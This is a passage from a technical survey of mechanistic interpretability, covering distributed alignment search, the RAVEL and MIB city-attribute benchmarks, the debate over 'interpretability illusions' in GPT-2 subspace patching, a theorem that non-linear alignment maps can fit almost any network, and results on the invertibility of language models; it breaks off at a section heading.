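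*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, specifies the high-level model. The model has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language, and another for the queried attribute, whose value it outputs. Nothing in the model connects the country with the continent, so it makes a definite prediction for a French city in Asia.

A different algorithm could store only the country and look up the continent from it when a prompt asks. Both algorithms answer every question about an ordinary city correctly. They differ if the experimenter copies the country from Tokyo into a run on Paris and the prompt asks for the continent. The answer stays "Europe" if the continent is stored separately, but becomes "Asia" if it is looked up from the country. As in the price task, the two algorithms give different answers only for a combination of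 values that does not occur, here a Japanese city in Europe. But a price answer depends on L and U together, whereas each prompt about a city asks for one attribute. The experimenter therefore checks the continent and the country in separate runs, and no single answer has to be consistent with both.

### Changing one fact and sparing the others

Ordinary DAS trains the rotation only to change the target attribute. Huang and colleagues also introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty when other attributes change. They tested both methods on Llama2-7B, a language model with a 4,096-dimensional vector at each position, using cities that had not appeared in training:

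| Copied attribute | DAS: changed | DAS: others spared | Multi-task DAS: changed | Multi-task DAS: others spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Average of all six | 73% | 51% | 57% | 90% |

When ordinary DAS copied the country, the other attributes kept their values in only 30% of tests. This is roughly what we would expect if the model looked up other facts from the country, but it could also mean that DAS selected a larger subspace than it needed, since nothing in its training discouraged that. The multi-task results partly support the second explanation, because they show a subspace that changes the country in two thirds of tests and leaves the other attributes unchanged in 83%. The separation is incomplete, and for all six attributes, the copied attribute changed less often than with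 ordinary DAS.

A model may not keep two facts apart even if they vary separately in the world, so joint reachability in the data is a poor guide to which values an experimenter can set independently in the network. Multi-task DAS could not separate latitude from longitude, although the two can occur in many combinations and Huang and colleagues describe them as less correlated than country and continent or country and time zone. It also could not separate country from language, although many countries have cities with different main languages. It did separate language from continent.

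Mueller and colleagues tested newer models on country, continent and language. DAS had the highest scores of the methods they compared. In its best layer, it reached these IIAs:

| Model | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 85% | 67% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 83% | 64% | 70% |

The prompt asks about the copied attribute in half of the tests and about a different attribute in the other half. An intervention that changed nothing would therefore score at least 50%, and copying the whole vector scored between 53% and 62%. The scores for country are modest compared with these baselines.

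The higher scores for continent would make sense if the continent depended on the country inside the model. An experimenter could then overwrite the continent without disturbing the country, but overwriting the country would also disturb the continent. A simpler explanation is that a continent is easier to change correctly because RAVEL has only six continents and 158 countries.

A low score also does not necessarily mean that the method failed. If a model looks up a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, but the benchmark counts a correct description of this mechanism as an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be inseparable in a given model, and think evidence of this would show how the model organises its knowledge.

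### A French city in South America, and a fictional one in Asia

Whether a combination of city facts is impossible depends on which cities and how many attributes the dataset includes. Suppose an experimenter copies the continent from Lima into a run on Paris. For the three attributes in MIB, the result is France, South America and French. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, has this combination, provided the dataset includes it and lists its country as France. For the six attributes in RAVEL, the combination is still impossible, because the latitude, longitude and time zone remain those of Paris.

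No real city is in both France and Asia, but a prompt could describe one. RAVEL's prompts are questions about real cities and sentences about them from Wikipedia. If we allow any prompt, we can include a novel in which Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia. If the model then outputs "Asia" when asked for the continent and "France" when asked for the country, the two values are jointly reachable in the algorithm.

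This does not make the patched activations reachable. The experimenter patches the vector at the last token of "Paris", which a left-to-right model computes only from "Paris" and the text before it, so a description that follows the name can't affect it. If the description comes first, the model may still store the usual facts about Paris at that position and take "Asia" from the earlier sentence when it answers. The fictional prompt would then lead to the same two answers as the patch, but the vector at "Paris" would never combine Asia with France.

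An experimenter could check this by recording the vector at "Paris" after the fictional description and comparing its continent and country coordinates with those in the patched run. If they are similar, the patch approximates a state the model enters when it processes text about an imaginary city. If they differ, RAVEL's scores still measure how well a method can control the model's answers but provide little evidence about how the model represents a city whose facts conflict with the real world.

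## Subspace patching in GPT-2: real components that add up to an activation never seen

An intervention can create an activation that no input produces by combining two facts that never go together, such as a city being in both France and Asia. A subspace patch, as in DAS, can also do this when it changes only one variable and both values of that variable are ordinary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argued that such a patch can lead to the predicted answer through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. They called this an interpretability illusion, but several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that it is not an illusion.

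### A direction that no input activates

A layer can have two orthogonal directions, one *disconnected* and one *dormant*. The disconnected direction varies across inputs, but the later weights don't pass it on to the output. The dormant direction is zero on every allowed input, but would change the output if it were active. In ordinary runs, neither direction carries information from the input to the output.

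Write the layer's state as a pair, with the disconnected value first and the dormant value second. Let the base state be (p, 0) and the source state (p + d, 0). The experimenter patches along the diagonal between the two directions, v = (1, 1)/√2. For one direction and one source, the DAS formula becomes

ĥ = h(b) + (v·h(s) − v·h(b)) v.

The term in brackets is d/√2, so

ĥ = (p, 0) + (d/√2)(1/√2, 1/√2) = (p + d/2, d/2).

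The patched state has moved by d/2 along both directions. With p = 1 and d = 4, the numbers are:

| State | Disconnected | Dormant | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patched | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal copies the source's sum of the two values, 5, and keeps the base's difference, 1. These are separately reachable but not jointly reachable, because the dormant value is always 0, which makes the sum and the difference equal on every input. Combining them gives the dormant direction a value of 2, which no input produces.

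If v is at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the dormant value becomes d · sin α · cos α. This is largest at 45 degrees, where it is d/2, so a search that rewards changes in the output will tend towards this angle.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem using a network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1 gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and h₃ = 1. The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been patched, although h₃ is still 1.

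### Predicting a name

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model, GPT-2 Small, using a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had already studied how GPT-2 does this. They found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a list of 768 numbers at each position to which every layer adds its output.

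Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a small network with 3,072 hidden units, which seemed to contribute little to the task. Its output weights turn the 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the total, have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations, at the last word of the prompt, that would control the order of the names. They trained it on two sentence templates and tested it on a third, with new names, objects and places.

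In each test, the base and source differed only in which of the two names came first. A successful patch would make GPT-2 predict the repeated name, John. To measure partial success, the researchers compared the two names' logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The correct name's logit was higher by about 3.3 on average, which makes that name about 27 times as probable as the other. The main measure is the fraction of this difference that a patch removes:

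reduction = 1 − (difference after the patch) / (difference before the patch).

At a 100% reduction, the two names are equally probable, and above 100% the wrong name is more probable. A 46.7% reduction would still leave the correct name about six times as probable as the wrong one.

| What the experimenter copies | Reduction | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
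| The direction DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output weights use | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream vector after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while copying all 3,072 activations slightly increased it. The full set of activations came from a single source run, so those values are jointly reachable. The large effect appeared only when the experimenters combined one direction from the source with the other 3,071 dimensions from the base.

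The figure of 13.5% overstates how much of the effect came from the part that the output weights use. That part had a length of about 0.75, but the experimenters rescaled it to length 1 before patching along it. Its contribution in the original patch is therefore only 0.75², or about 0.56, times as large. If the logits respond in proportion, it accounts for about 7.6 of the 46.7 percentage points, and the other 39 points, or 84% of the effect, come from differences between base and source that the output weights remove in ordinary runs.

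Makelov and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on anything the MLP had learned. They trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was larger than with the real MLP. They concluded that such a direction exists because of where the MLP is in the network. The MLP's hidden units receive the signal from the residual stream, so some direction in them differs with the order of the names. The MLP's output weights can write almost anything to the residual stream, so some other direction would produce the signal if it were active. DAS only has to combine these two directions. They expect such a direction in any MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it.

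For the direction in the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part that has no effect on the name-copying heads lowered the patch's effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified also write to this direction in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues therefore present it as a success for DAS. Still, patching this direction had a larger effect than patching in the complete source vector, so even this patch may slightly exaggerate the natural signal.

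### Why ignored directions need not be a fault

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the critique (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

The reply's main argument is that a layer's states vary in whatever directions the earlier weights create, and these can overlap with directions that the later weights ignore. A direction can therefore carry a variable faithfully and still have a component in the ignored directions. Even h₃ in the copying network has one. The output 2h₂ + h₃ doesn't change if h₃ rises by 2 while h₂ falls by 1, so the later weights ignore that combined change, although it includes h₃.

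Wu and colleagues then apply the critics' own test to h₃. They split it into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching only the first part from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject the one unit that obviously carries the number. Laird (2024) repeats this result in *Distributed Alignment Search*, a summary of the method and its critics.

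However, the 20% depends on the length of the vector. The useful part has a length of about 0.45, which Wu and colleagues kept, whereas the critics rescaled such parts to length 1. After rescaling, patching along the useful part changes the output all the way to 5, so h₃ passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it.

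The rescaled test has the opposite weakness, because in the copying network it passes too many directions. The output weights respond only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so the useful part of any patch that affects the output points that way, and patching along it always transfers the whole number. The suspicious diagonal between h₁ and h₂ therefore passes just as h₃ does. The test can distinguish directions in GPT-2's MLP because the output weights there respond to 768 dimensions.

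More generally, if a direction runs exactly along the line on which base and source differ, the rescaled patch along its useful part has the same effect on the next layer as the original patch, however much of the direction the later weights ignore. Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored component is not a fault in itself, but that alone does not explain the result in GPT-2, where most of the effect disappeared. For that to happen, the patch must also turn differences along ignored directions into changes along directions that the later weights use.

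### What the experiments establish

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments show anyone being misled. The patch in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets about 91% of the prompts right. In their own work on Alpaca, an IIA of about 85% was normal, so they would conclude from 4% that DAS had found nothing.

They argue that the reduction in logit difference can make a negligible change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference, but the model still gives the same answer. In that example the two names start out almost equally likely, whereas GPT-2 starts with a much higher probability for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the reduction in logit difference because several components usually share a task. One component might move the model halfway towards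 another answer without changing its output, but three such components together would change it.

A second experiment had a higher success rate but a weaker design. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, to change facts, for instance so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the patch included only the part of the direction that the output weights use. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer and may not work for any other fact. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this point in the conference version of their critique, where they write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

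When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 Small, they reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 4% in the MLP. So both groups think that attention, not the MLP, supplies the order of the names. Neither of the critics' experiments produced a direction that both relied on a dormant route and had a high IIA on new examples. Enlarging the MLP subspace from one dimension to 100 raised the share of changed answers to only 13%.

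The experiments show that DAS can find and use a dormant route, and that the logit difference can make the result look important. They don't show that the result would have met a requirement of high IIA on new examples. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later described a related problem in which the direction that changes the output is active in ordinary runs but serves another purpose.

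### Where joint reachability matters

The reply says that "interchange interventions will operate on this submanifold by construction", where the submanifold is the set of states that inputs produce. This holds when the experimenter copies a whole layer from one source, but not for a subspace patch. In the copying network, inputs produce only states of the form (x, 0, x), but the diagonal patch produces (3, 2, 1).

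But a patch can produce an unreachable state without being misleading. Copying h₃ itself from a run on 5 into a run on 1 produces (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. The mismatch is harmless because it affects only h₁, which the output ignores. A rule against unreachable states would exclude this patch along with the diagonal one.

A rule that allows mismatches in ignored directions would accept both. The diagonal patch gives (3, 2, 1), while an ordinary run on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). These states differ in all three units, but 2h₂ + h₃ is 5 in both, so the output weights ignore the combined difference. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a change that a set of weights ignores is harmless to claims about their combined result but may undermine claims about individual connections. The diagonal patch is compatible with the claim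 that the layer passes on x, but it is misleading as evidence that the connection from h₂ normally helps to do so.

A deeper disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly which states are reachable. Replace h₁ and h₂ with the coordinates

s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and t = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

The output is then √2·s + √2·t + h₃, and on an ordinary input the three terms are x, −x and x. In this description, s carries the number to the output, and t cancels its contribution. Patching the diagonal changes s but not t, so the two no longer cancel. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one correct abstraction, and that the patch reveals a real fact about the network.

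Makelov and colleagues accept that nothing in the copying network favours one set of coordinates, but they think it unlikely that GPT-2's MLP contains two strong signals that always cancel. The result with the random MLP suggests that the same pair would appear in almost any MLP at that location, whether or not training put it there. They also argue that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work in language models, so a description that mixes their activations explains less. The dispute is over what counts as part of a mechanism. It resembles the earlier question about the readouts max(0, O − A) and |O − A|, because in both the response to an unreachable state is real but ordinary runs never use it.

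### Tests that could separate the two readings

An experimenter can copy the two components separately, and then both together. In the numerical example, this gives four different patches:

| What comes from the source | Patched state | Dormant direction active? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected value only | (5, 0) | no |
| Dormant value only | (1, 0) | no |
| Both values | (5, 0) | no |
| Their sum only | (3, 2) | yes |

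Copying both values removes the effect, even though it transfers more from the source than copying only their sum. If the patched direction carried the variable in ordinary runs, copying a larger subspace that contains it should usually preserve the effect.

Makelov and colleagues ran this test on their 100-dimensional subspaces. They split each of the 100 directions into a part that the later weights use and a part that they ignore, then copied all 200 dimensions from the source. In the MLP, the reduction in logit difference fell from 62% to 17%. In the residual stream, where they defined the used part by what one of the name-copying heads reads, it hardly changed, from 190% to 200%. The result supports their view that the two locations differ, and it doesn't depend on the scaling of a single vector. It cannot rule out the cancelling signals, because copying both together would restore the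 cancellation.

In the copying network, the dormant direction is never active, because h₂ is 0 for every x. In GPT-2, "dormant" means only that the direction hardly varies across the prompts of the name task, so it could be active on other inputs. An experimenter could record the activation along this direction on a large sample of ordinary text and check whether it ever reaches the values that the patch creates.

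If the dormant direction never takes the patched value on a wider set of inputs, the patch relies on a response that the model has not been seen to use. If it does, the value is separately reachable on those inputs, and the texts that produce it may show what the direction is for. Those texts would support the claim that the MLP carries the order of the two names only if they involved that order. The experimenter would also need to check that the dormant value occurs together with the rest of the patched state.

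## Random networks that pass the test: alignment maps and mixed states

The search that found a dormant route in GPT-2's MLP used a rotation, which can only turn a layer's axes. The definition of causal abstraction allows an alignment map to be any invertible function, including one that rearranges the space of activations point by point. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, proves that such a map can align any algorithm that solves a task with any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. In the paper's experiments, some networks with random weights reached 100% IIA. The proof relies on mixed states that no input produces, so a rule against such states might seem to prevent the result.

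### A separate source for each variable

The researchers call an intervention *input-restricted* if the values it sets come from ordinary runs of the network or from runs under earlier interventions of the same kind. They introduce this restriction because the set of all possible interventions is hard to analyse.

Suppose the algorithm has the variables V₁, …, Vₖ, and let Yⱼ be the coordinates that the alignment map assigns to Vⱼ. To change all k variables in the run on a base b, the experimenter sets

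(Y₁, …, Yₖ) ← (Y₁(s₁), …, Yₖ(sₖ)),

where Yⱼ(sⱼ) is the value of Yⱼ on the source sⱼ. Each variable has its own source, so the values need only be separately reachable, as in Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction. If a source run is itself under intervention, even that can fail, as with the value N = 1 in the exclusive-or network.

An algorithm is an *input-restricted distributed abstraction* of a network if there is an alignment map for which the two agree under all such interventions.

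### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Different inputs never lead to the same state in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation state makes the later layers give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
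5. The network solves the task.

If these assumptions hold, every algorithm that solves the task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network, whatever its intermediate steps. The researchers consider them reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third can fail. For instance, a language model's output layer may be unable to rank certain words first, although this seems to be rare in practice.

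An old argument in philosophy says that, on a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Philosophers presumed that causal requirements would rule this out, but the theorem applies to a definition that already includes them. If the translation between network and algorithm is unconstrained, every network still implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) therefore discusses the theorem as a new version of this triviality argument.

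### How the proof uses mixed states

The exclusive-or network with the third hidden unit, C, which copies the bit a, is small enough to show the construction. Its four inputs lead to four different states, as the second assumption requires. Let the map give each state a number and write that number into all three new coordinates:

| Input (a, b) | Units A, O, C | Coordinates Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ |
|---|---|---|
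| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |

The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable A, which is 1 if Y₁ = 4 and 0 otherwise. The second stands for O, which is 0 if Y₂ = 1 and 1 otherwise. The third is not assigned to a variable.

Copying Y₁ from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) gives the coordinates (4, 1, 1). None of the four inputs produces these coordinates, so the table doesn't determine which activations they stand for. The algorithm "O and not A" predicts an output of 0 here, so the map can turn (4, 1, 1) into A = 0, O = 0 and C = 0.001, from which the network outputs 0. The algorithm "exactly one of A and O is true" predicts 1, so for that algorithm the map can use A = 0, O = 1 and C = 0.001 instead. In both cases the map labels the state "A = 1", although the unit A holds 0.

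There are 64 ways to choose a base and two sources, and each gives a different triple of coordinates. Four of these triples belong to inputs. An alignment map can give each of the other 60 its own value of C, which the readout ignores, and values of A and O that produce the predicted answer. Both algorithms therefore reach an IIA of 100%, whether the readout is max(0, O − A) or |O − A|, although without a map a single unreachable state was enough to tell the two readouts apart.

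The general proof has the same steps:

1. Choose one coordinate for each variable, leaving at least one spare coordinate in every layer.
2. Give every state that occurs in the layer a different number in each coordinate, so that any one coordinate identifies the whole state. This is possible because the states are countable and the real numbers are not.
3. Form all combinations of these numbers. If Cⱼ is the set of numbers that occur in coordinate j, and C₀ is the corresponding set for the spare coordinates, the states that interventions can create are C₁ × … × Cₖ × C₀.
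4. Set aside the combinations that already belong to a state. For each of the others, choose an unused activation state from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The last step always has enough unused states. By the third assumption, some state leads to the required answer without a tie, and because the network is continuous, every state in a small region around it does too. That region contains uncountably many states, and only countably many are already in use.

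The proof explicitly requires that no input produces these new mixed states in the layer. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, patches in earlier layers must not produce them either.

### What a demand for joint reachability would change

Suppose we accept only tests that lead to a state some input produces. In the example, this leaves four of the 64 tests, those in which the base and both sources are the same input. These tests change nothing, and the network passes them because it solves the task. The same happens with the map in the general proof, because the spare coordinate always comes from the base and identifies it. Discarding tests can never turn a pass into a failure, so the theorem still holds, and with only these tests left it no longer needs the third assumption.

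A stricter rule would restrict the map instead of the tests, accepting a map only if every interchange it defines leads to a reachable state. The map in the proof breaks this rule whenever an experimenter mixes two inputs. For some algorithms, no map could satisfy the rule. If an input produced a state with the coordinates for A = 1 and O = 0, the algorithm would have both values on that input, which is impossible. Under this rule, the theorem would fail for algorithms whose variables exclude certain combinations of values, such as the price check, in which an amount cannot be both too low and too high.

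In the equality task, however, a suitable map exists. Suppose the objects come from an infinite list, such as words, so that each of the four combinations of E₁ and E₂ has infinitely many inputs. We can group inputs with the same combination, number them 1, 2, 3 and so on within each group, and have the map describe each state with the coordinates E₁, E₂ and the input's number. Copying a different value of E₁ into the run on input 7 of one group then produces exactly the state of input 7 in another group. The network answers correctly from that state because it solves the task.

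Every patched state in this construction is fully reachable, but the map exists even for a network that never computes E₁ separately. The tests only repeat ordinary runs, described differently. Joint reachability is therefore not enough to make the definition informative if the map can be any invertible function.

Requiring mixed states to lie close to reachable ones would not be enough either. In the exclusive-or example, the state A = 0, O = 1 and C = 0.001 is only 0.001 away from the state that (0, 1) produces, and C could be smaller still. More generally, if the network answers an ordinary input without a tie, it gives the same answer throughout a small region around that input's state, so the map can place all the mixed states that need this answer there. The theorem depends mainly on the freedom to relabel states one at a time, which a rotation doesn't allow because one matrix determines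 where every combination goes.

### Training the maps

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. The researchers therefore trained three kinds of map on the same interchange tests. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and the researchers search for the best units for each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network whose input can be calculated exactly from its output. A RevNet with more or wider layers can represent more complicated functions.

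They began with the hierarchical equality task and trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions. The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the scores for E₁ and E₂ fell substantially in the network's third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, the scores were close to 100% in all three layers, which removed the evidence that the network keeps the two answers apart early on and combines them later.

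They then tested the same network at different stages of its training. Before any training, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with E₁ and E₂, in the best of five runs on the first layer. Geiger and colleagues, using rotations, had failed to raise the IIA above chance in small untrained networks. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually caught up with the most complex one.

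An untrained network violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the proof does not cover this result. The result is possible because nearly every test mixes activations from different inputs. If the base and source were the same, the map and its inverse would cancel out, and the network would give its usual answer, which is no better than a guess. When the inputs differ, the network's usual answers do not determine its output on the mixed state. If the activations still contain enough information about the inputs, a flexible map can compute the algorithm's output and produce a state that leads the network to give it. The network only has to give different answers in different regions of activation space. Including tests with identical base and source would expose the failure, because IIA on those tests is ordinary accuracy.

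The result was even more extreme for language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to predict which of two names comes next, and the algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With an eight-layer RevNet as the alignment map at the middle layer, the IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their IIA was lower after full training than before it. The researchers suggest that training had made the information in their activations harder to extract.

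In the largest model, task accuracy began to rise only after about 3,000 training steps, but the non-linear map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The linear map followed the model's accuracy more closely and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. The researchers say this inclines them to think the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they have no formal justification for this view. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's task accuracy, so it may also have contributed part of the solution.

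### Networks with a known algorithm

The scores of untrained networks show that a non-linear map can succeed where there is nothing to find. Another experiment tested whether it can distinguish two algorithms when the experimenter knows which one the network uses. The input is a list of six objects, and the correct answer is

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

By the distributive law, this is the same as "x₃ = x₄, and either x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆". The first form suggests an algorithm, called And-Or-And, that stores the results of the two brackets. The second suggests one, called And-Or, that stores whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other pairs matches.

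The researchers used interchange intervention training to build one of the algorithms into a network, fixed the weights, and then looked for both:

| Algorithm built in | Linear map: that algorithm | Linear map: the other | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 100% | about 75% | almost no difference |
| And-Or | 100% | about 65% | 100% for both |

The linear scores are for the second layer. The identity and linear maps both identified the right algorithm, while the non-linear map made the two algorithms practically indistinguishable. For each algorithm, ordinary inputs produce every combination of values of its two variables, so impossible combinations cannot explain the result. The numbering used for the equality task would also give each algorithm a map whose patched states are all fully reachable.

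### The hypothesis that stayed near 50%

One hypothesis about the equality network, that it uses an algorithm that stores the identity of x₁, scored around 50% with all three maps, which is chance. But the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold.

The researchers first checked whether the RevNet could fit its own training examples. Its IIA on those examples was no higher than 55% when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99% when there were only 1,000. The RevNet could therefore memorise a small set but lacked the capacity for the function that the full set required.

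They also checked whether the network had lost the information about x₁. Among 1.28 million random inputs, no two led to the same hidden state, and ten repetitions gave the same result. But inputs with the same values of E₁ and E₂ led to very similar states. In the third layer, the closest pairs were about 0.0003 apart on average across the repetitions, compared with 0.015 for pairs that differed in E₁ or E₂. The information about x₁ was still present, but only in tiny differences that would be hard to separate with a map of limited size.

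### What the theorem does not promise

The researchers stress that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The construction uses complete information about the network and every intervention, which the researchers describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

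The language-model result depended on this. In the main experiment, the training and test sets contained different sentences but shared names. When the researchers tested on new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear map scored reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model, which can do the task, from the untrained one, which cannot.

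Testing on new inputs did not solve the problem in the smaller networks, because a map can learn a general rule that the network does not implement. The objects in the equality task are random lists of numbers, so the test inputs contained objects that the map was not trained on, yet the IIA in the untrained network was still over 80%. In the distributive-law task, both algorithms also passed on new inputs.

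The researchers compare this problem to an earlier debate about probes. A powerful probe may learn to calculate a quantity itself instead of finding it in the activations, and no one found a generally accepted way to decide how powerful a probe should be. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps if there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. A linear map allows less freedom but doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation, since the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe can mislead linear searches too.

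### Whether different prompts can share a state

The theorem's second assumption holds for language models under fairly general conditions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an untrained transformer almost surely gives different inputs different states in each layer, where a state consists of the vectors at all positions. It also conjectures that the vector at the last position alone is enough to identify the input.

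Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove this for the last position and extend it to trained models. For two prompts, consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth activation functions of a certain type, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. Some weights separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case. They also prove that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot move the weights into that set. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

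The property concerns only states that prompts produce. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention, normalisation and other components of a transformer can each map different vectors to the same vector. Language models are invertible only in what the paper calls an input-restricted sense. Two different patched states may therefore become identical in later layers, even if states produced by different prompts never do.

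Nikolaou and colleagues also turned their result into an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers a prompt from a layer's vectors. At each position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the recorded vector, then moves to the next. Mishra and colleagues used SipIt to test their claim that no prompt produces steered activations. In three small language models, it recovered every original prompt from the ordinary activations but always failed at the first token when given the steered ones. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt. Putting up to 64 worked examples before the prompt, to imitate the effect of steering, moved the activations further from the steered ones.

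SipIt would fail similarly on a layer whose last vector has been patched. It would recover the base tokens before that position and then almost surely find no match for the patched vector. The exception is a source that differs from the base only in its last token, because the patched layer is then identical to the source's own.

### Why exact reachability is too strict

Even an infinite list of prompts reaches a set of vectors with zero volume in activation space. To see this, we can draw a region of volume ε/2 around the first prompt's vector, one of volume ε/4 around the second, ε/8 around the third, and so on. Together the regions contain every reachable vector, and their total volume is at most ε, which we can make as small as we like.

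The reason is that prompts consist of separate tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the blocks of a typical transformer can produce any output if the input can be any list of vectors. Such a block adds a correction to its input x:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN rescales the input to a standard size. To produce a chosen output y, we need an x that equals y − f(LN(x)). The rescaled input is bounded, so the correction is too, and the right-hand side always stays within some ball around y. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the x we need.

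The same patched state can therefore be reachable from arbitrary input vectors but not from prompts. The result also supports most of the alignment theorem's third assumption. If the later blocks can produce any final state, every answer the output layer can give is available from every earlier layer.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, which complicates the argument from volume. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them, which allows about 2^15,992 prompts. A vector of 768 numbers has 2^24,576 possible settings at 32 bits per number but only 2^12,288 at 16 bits. At the lower precision there are more prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a vector, and counting can no longer show that a given vector is unreachable. Counting still works for a whole layer at 16 bits, because each additional token offers about 16 bits of choice but adds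 a vector of 12,288 bits. Nearly all the layer states that the computer could store therefore correspond to no prompt. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues does not cover rounding, but their experiments gave similar results in a model with 4-bit weights.

Most causal claims also do not require an exact match, because the rest of the network will usually respond the same way to two states that differ only in the tenth decimal place. Mishra and colleagues do not say how close steered activations can come to those that prompts produce.

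## Measuring how far patched states lie from natural ones, and bringing them closer

If prompts hardly ever produce a patched state exactly, an investigator needs to know how far the state lies from natural ones and whether the gap changes the network's response. Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Christopher Potts examine both questions in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, where they call the gap *divergence*.

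### Swapping coordinates on a disc

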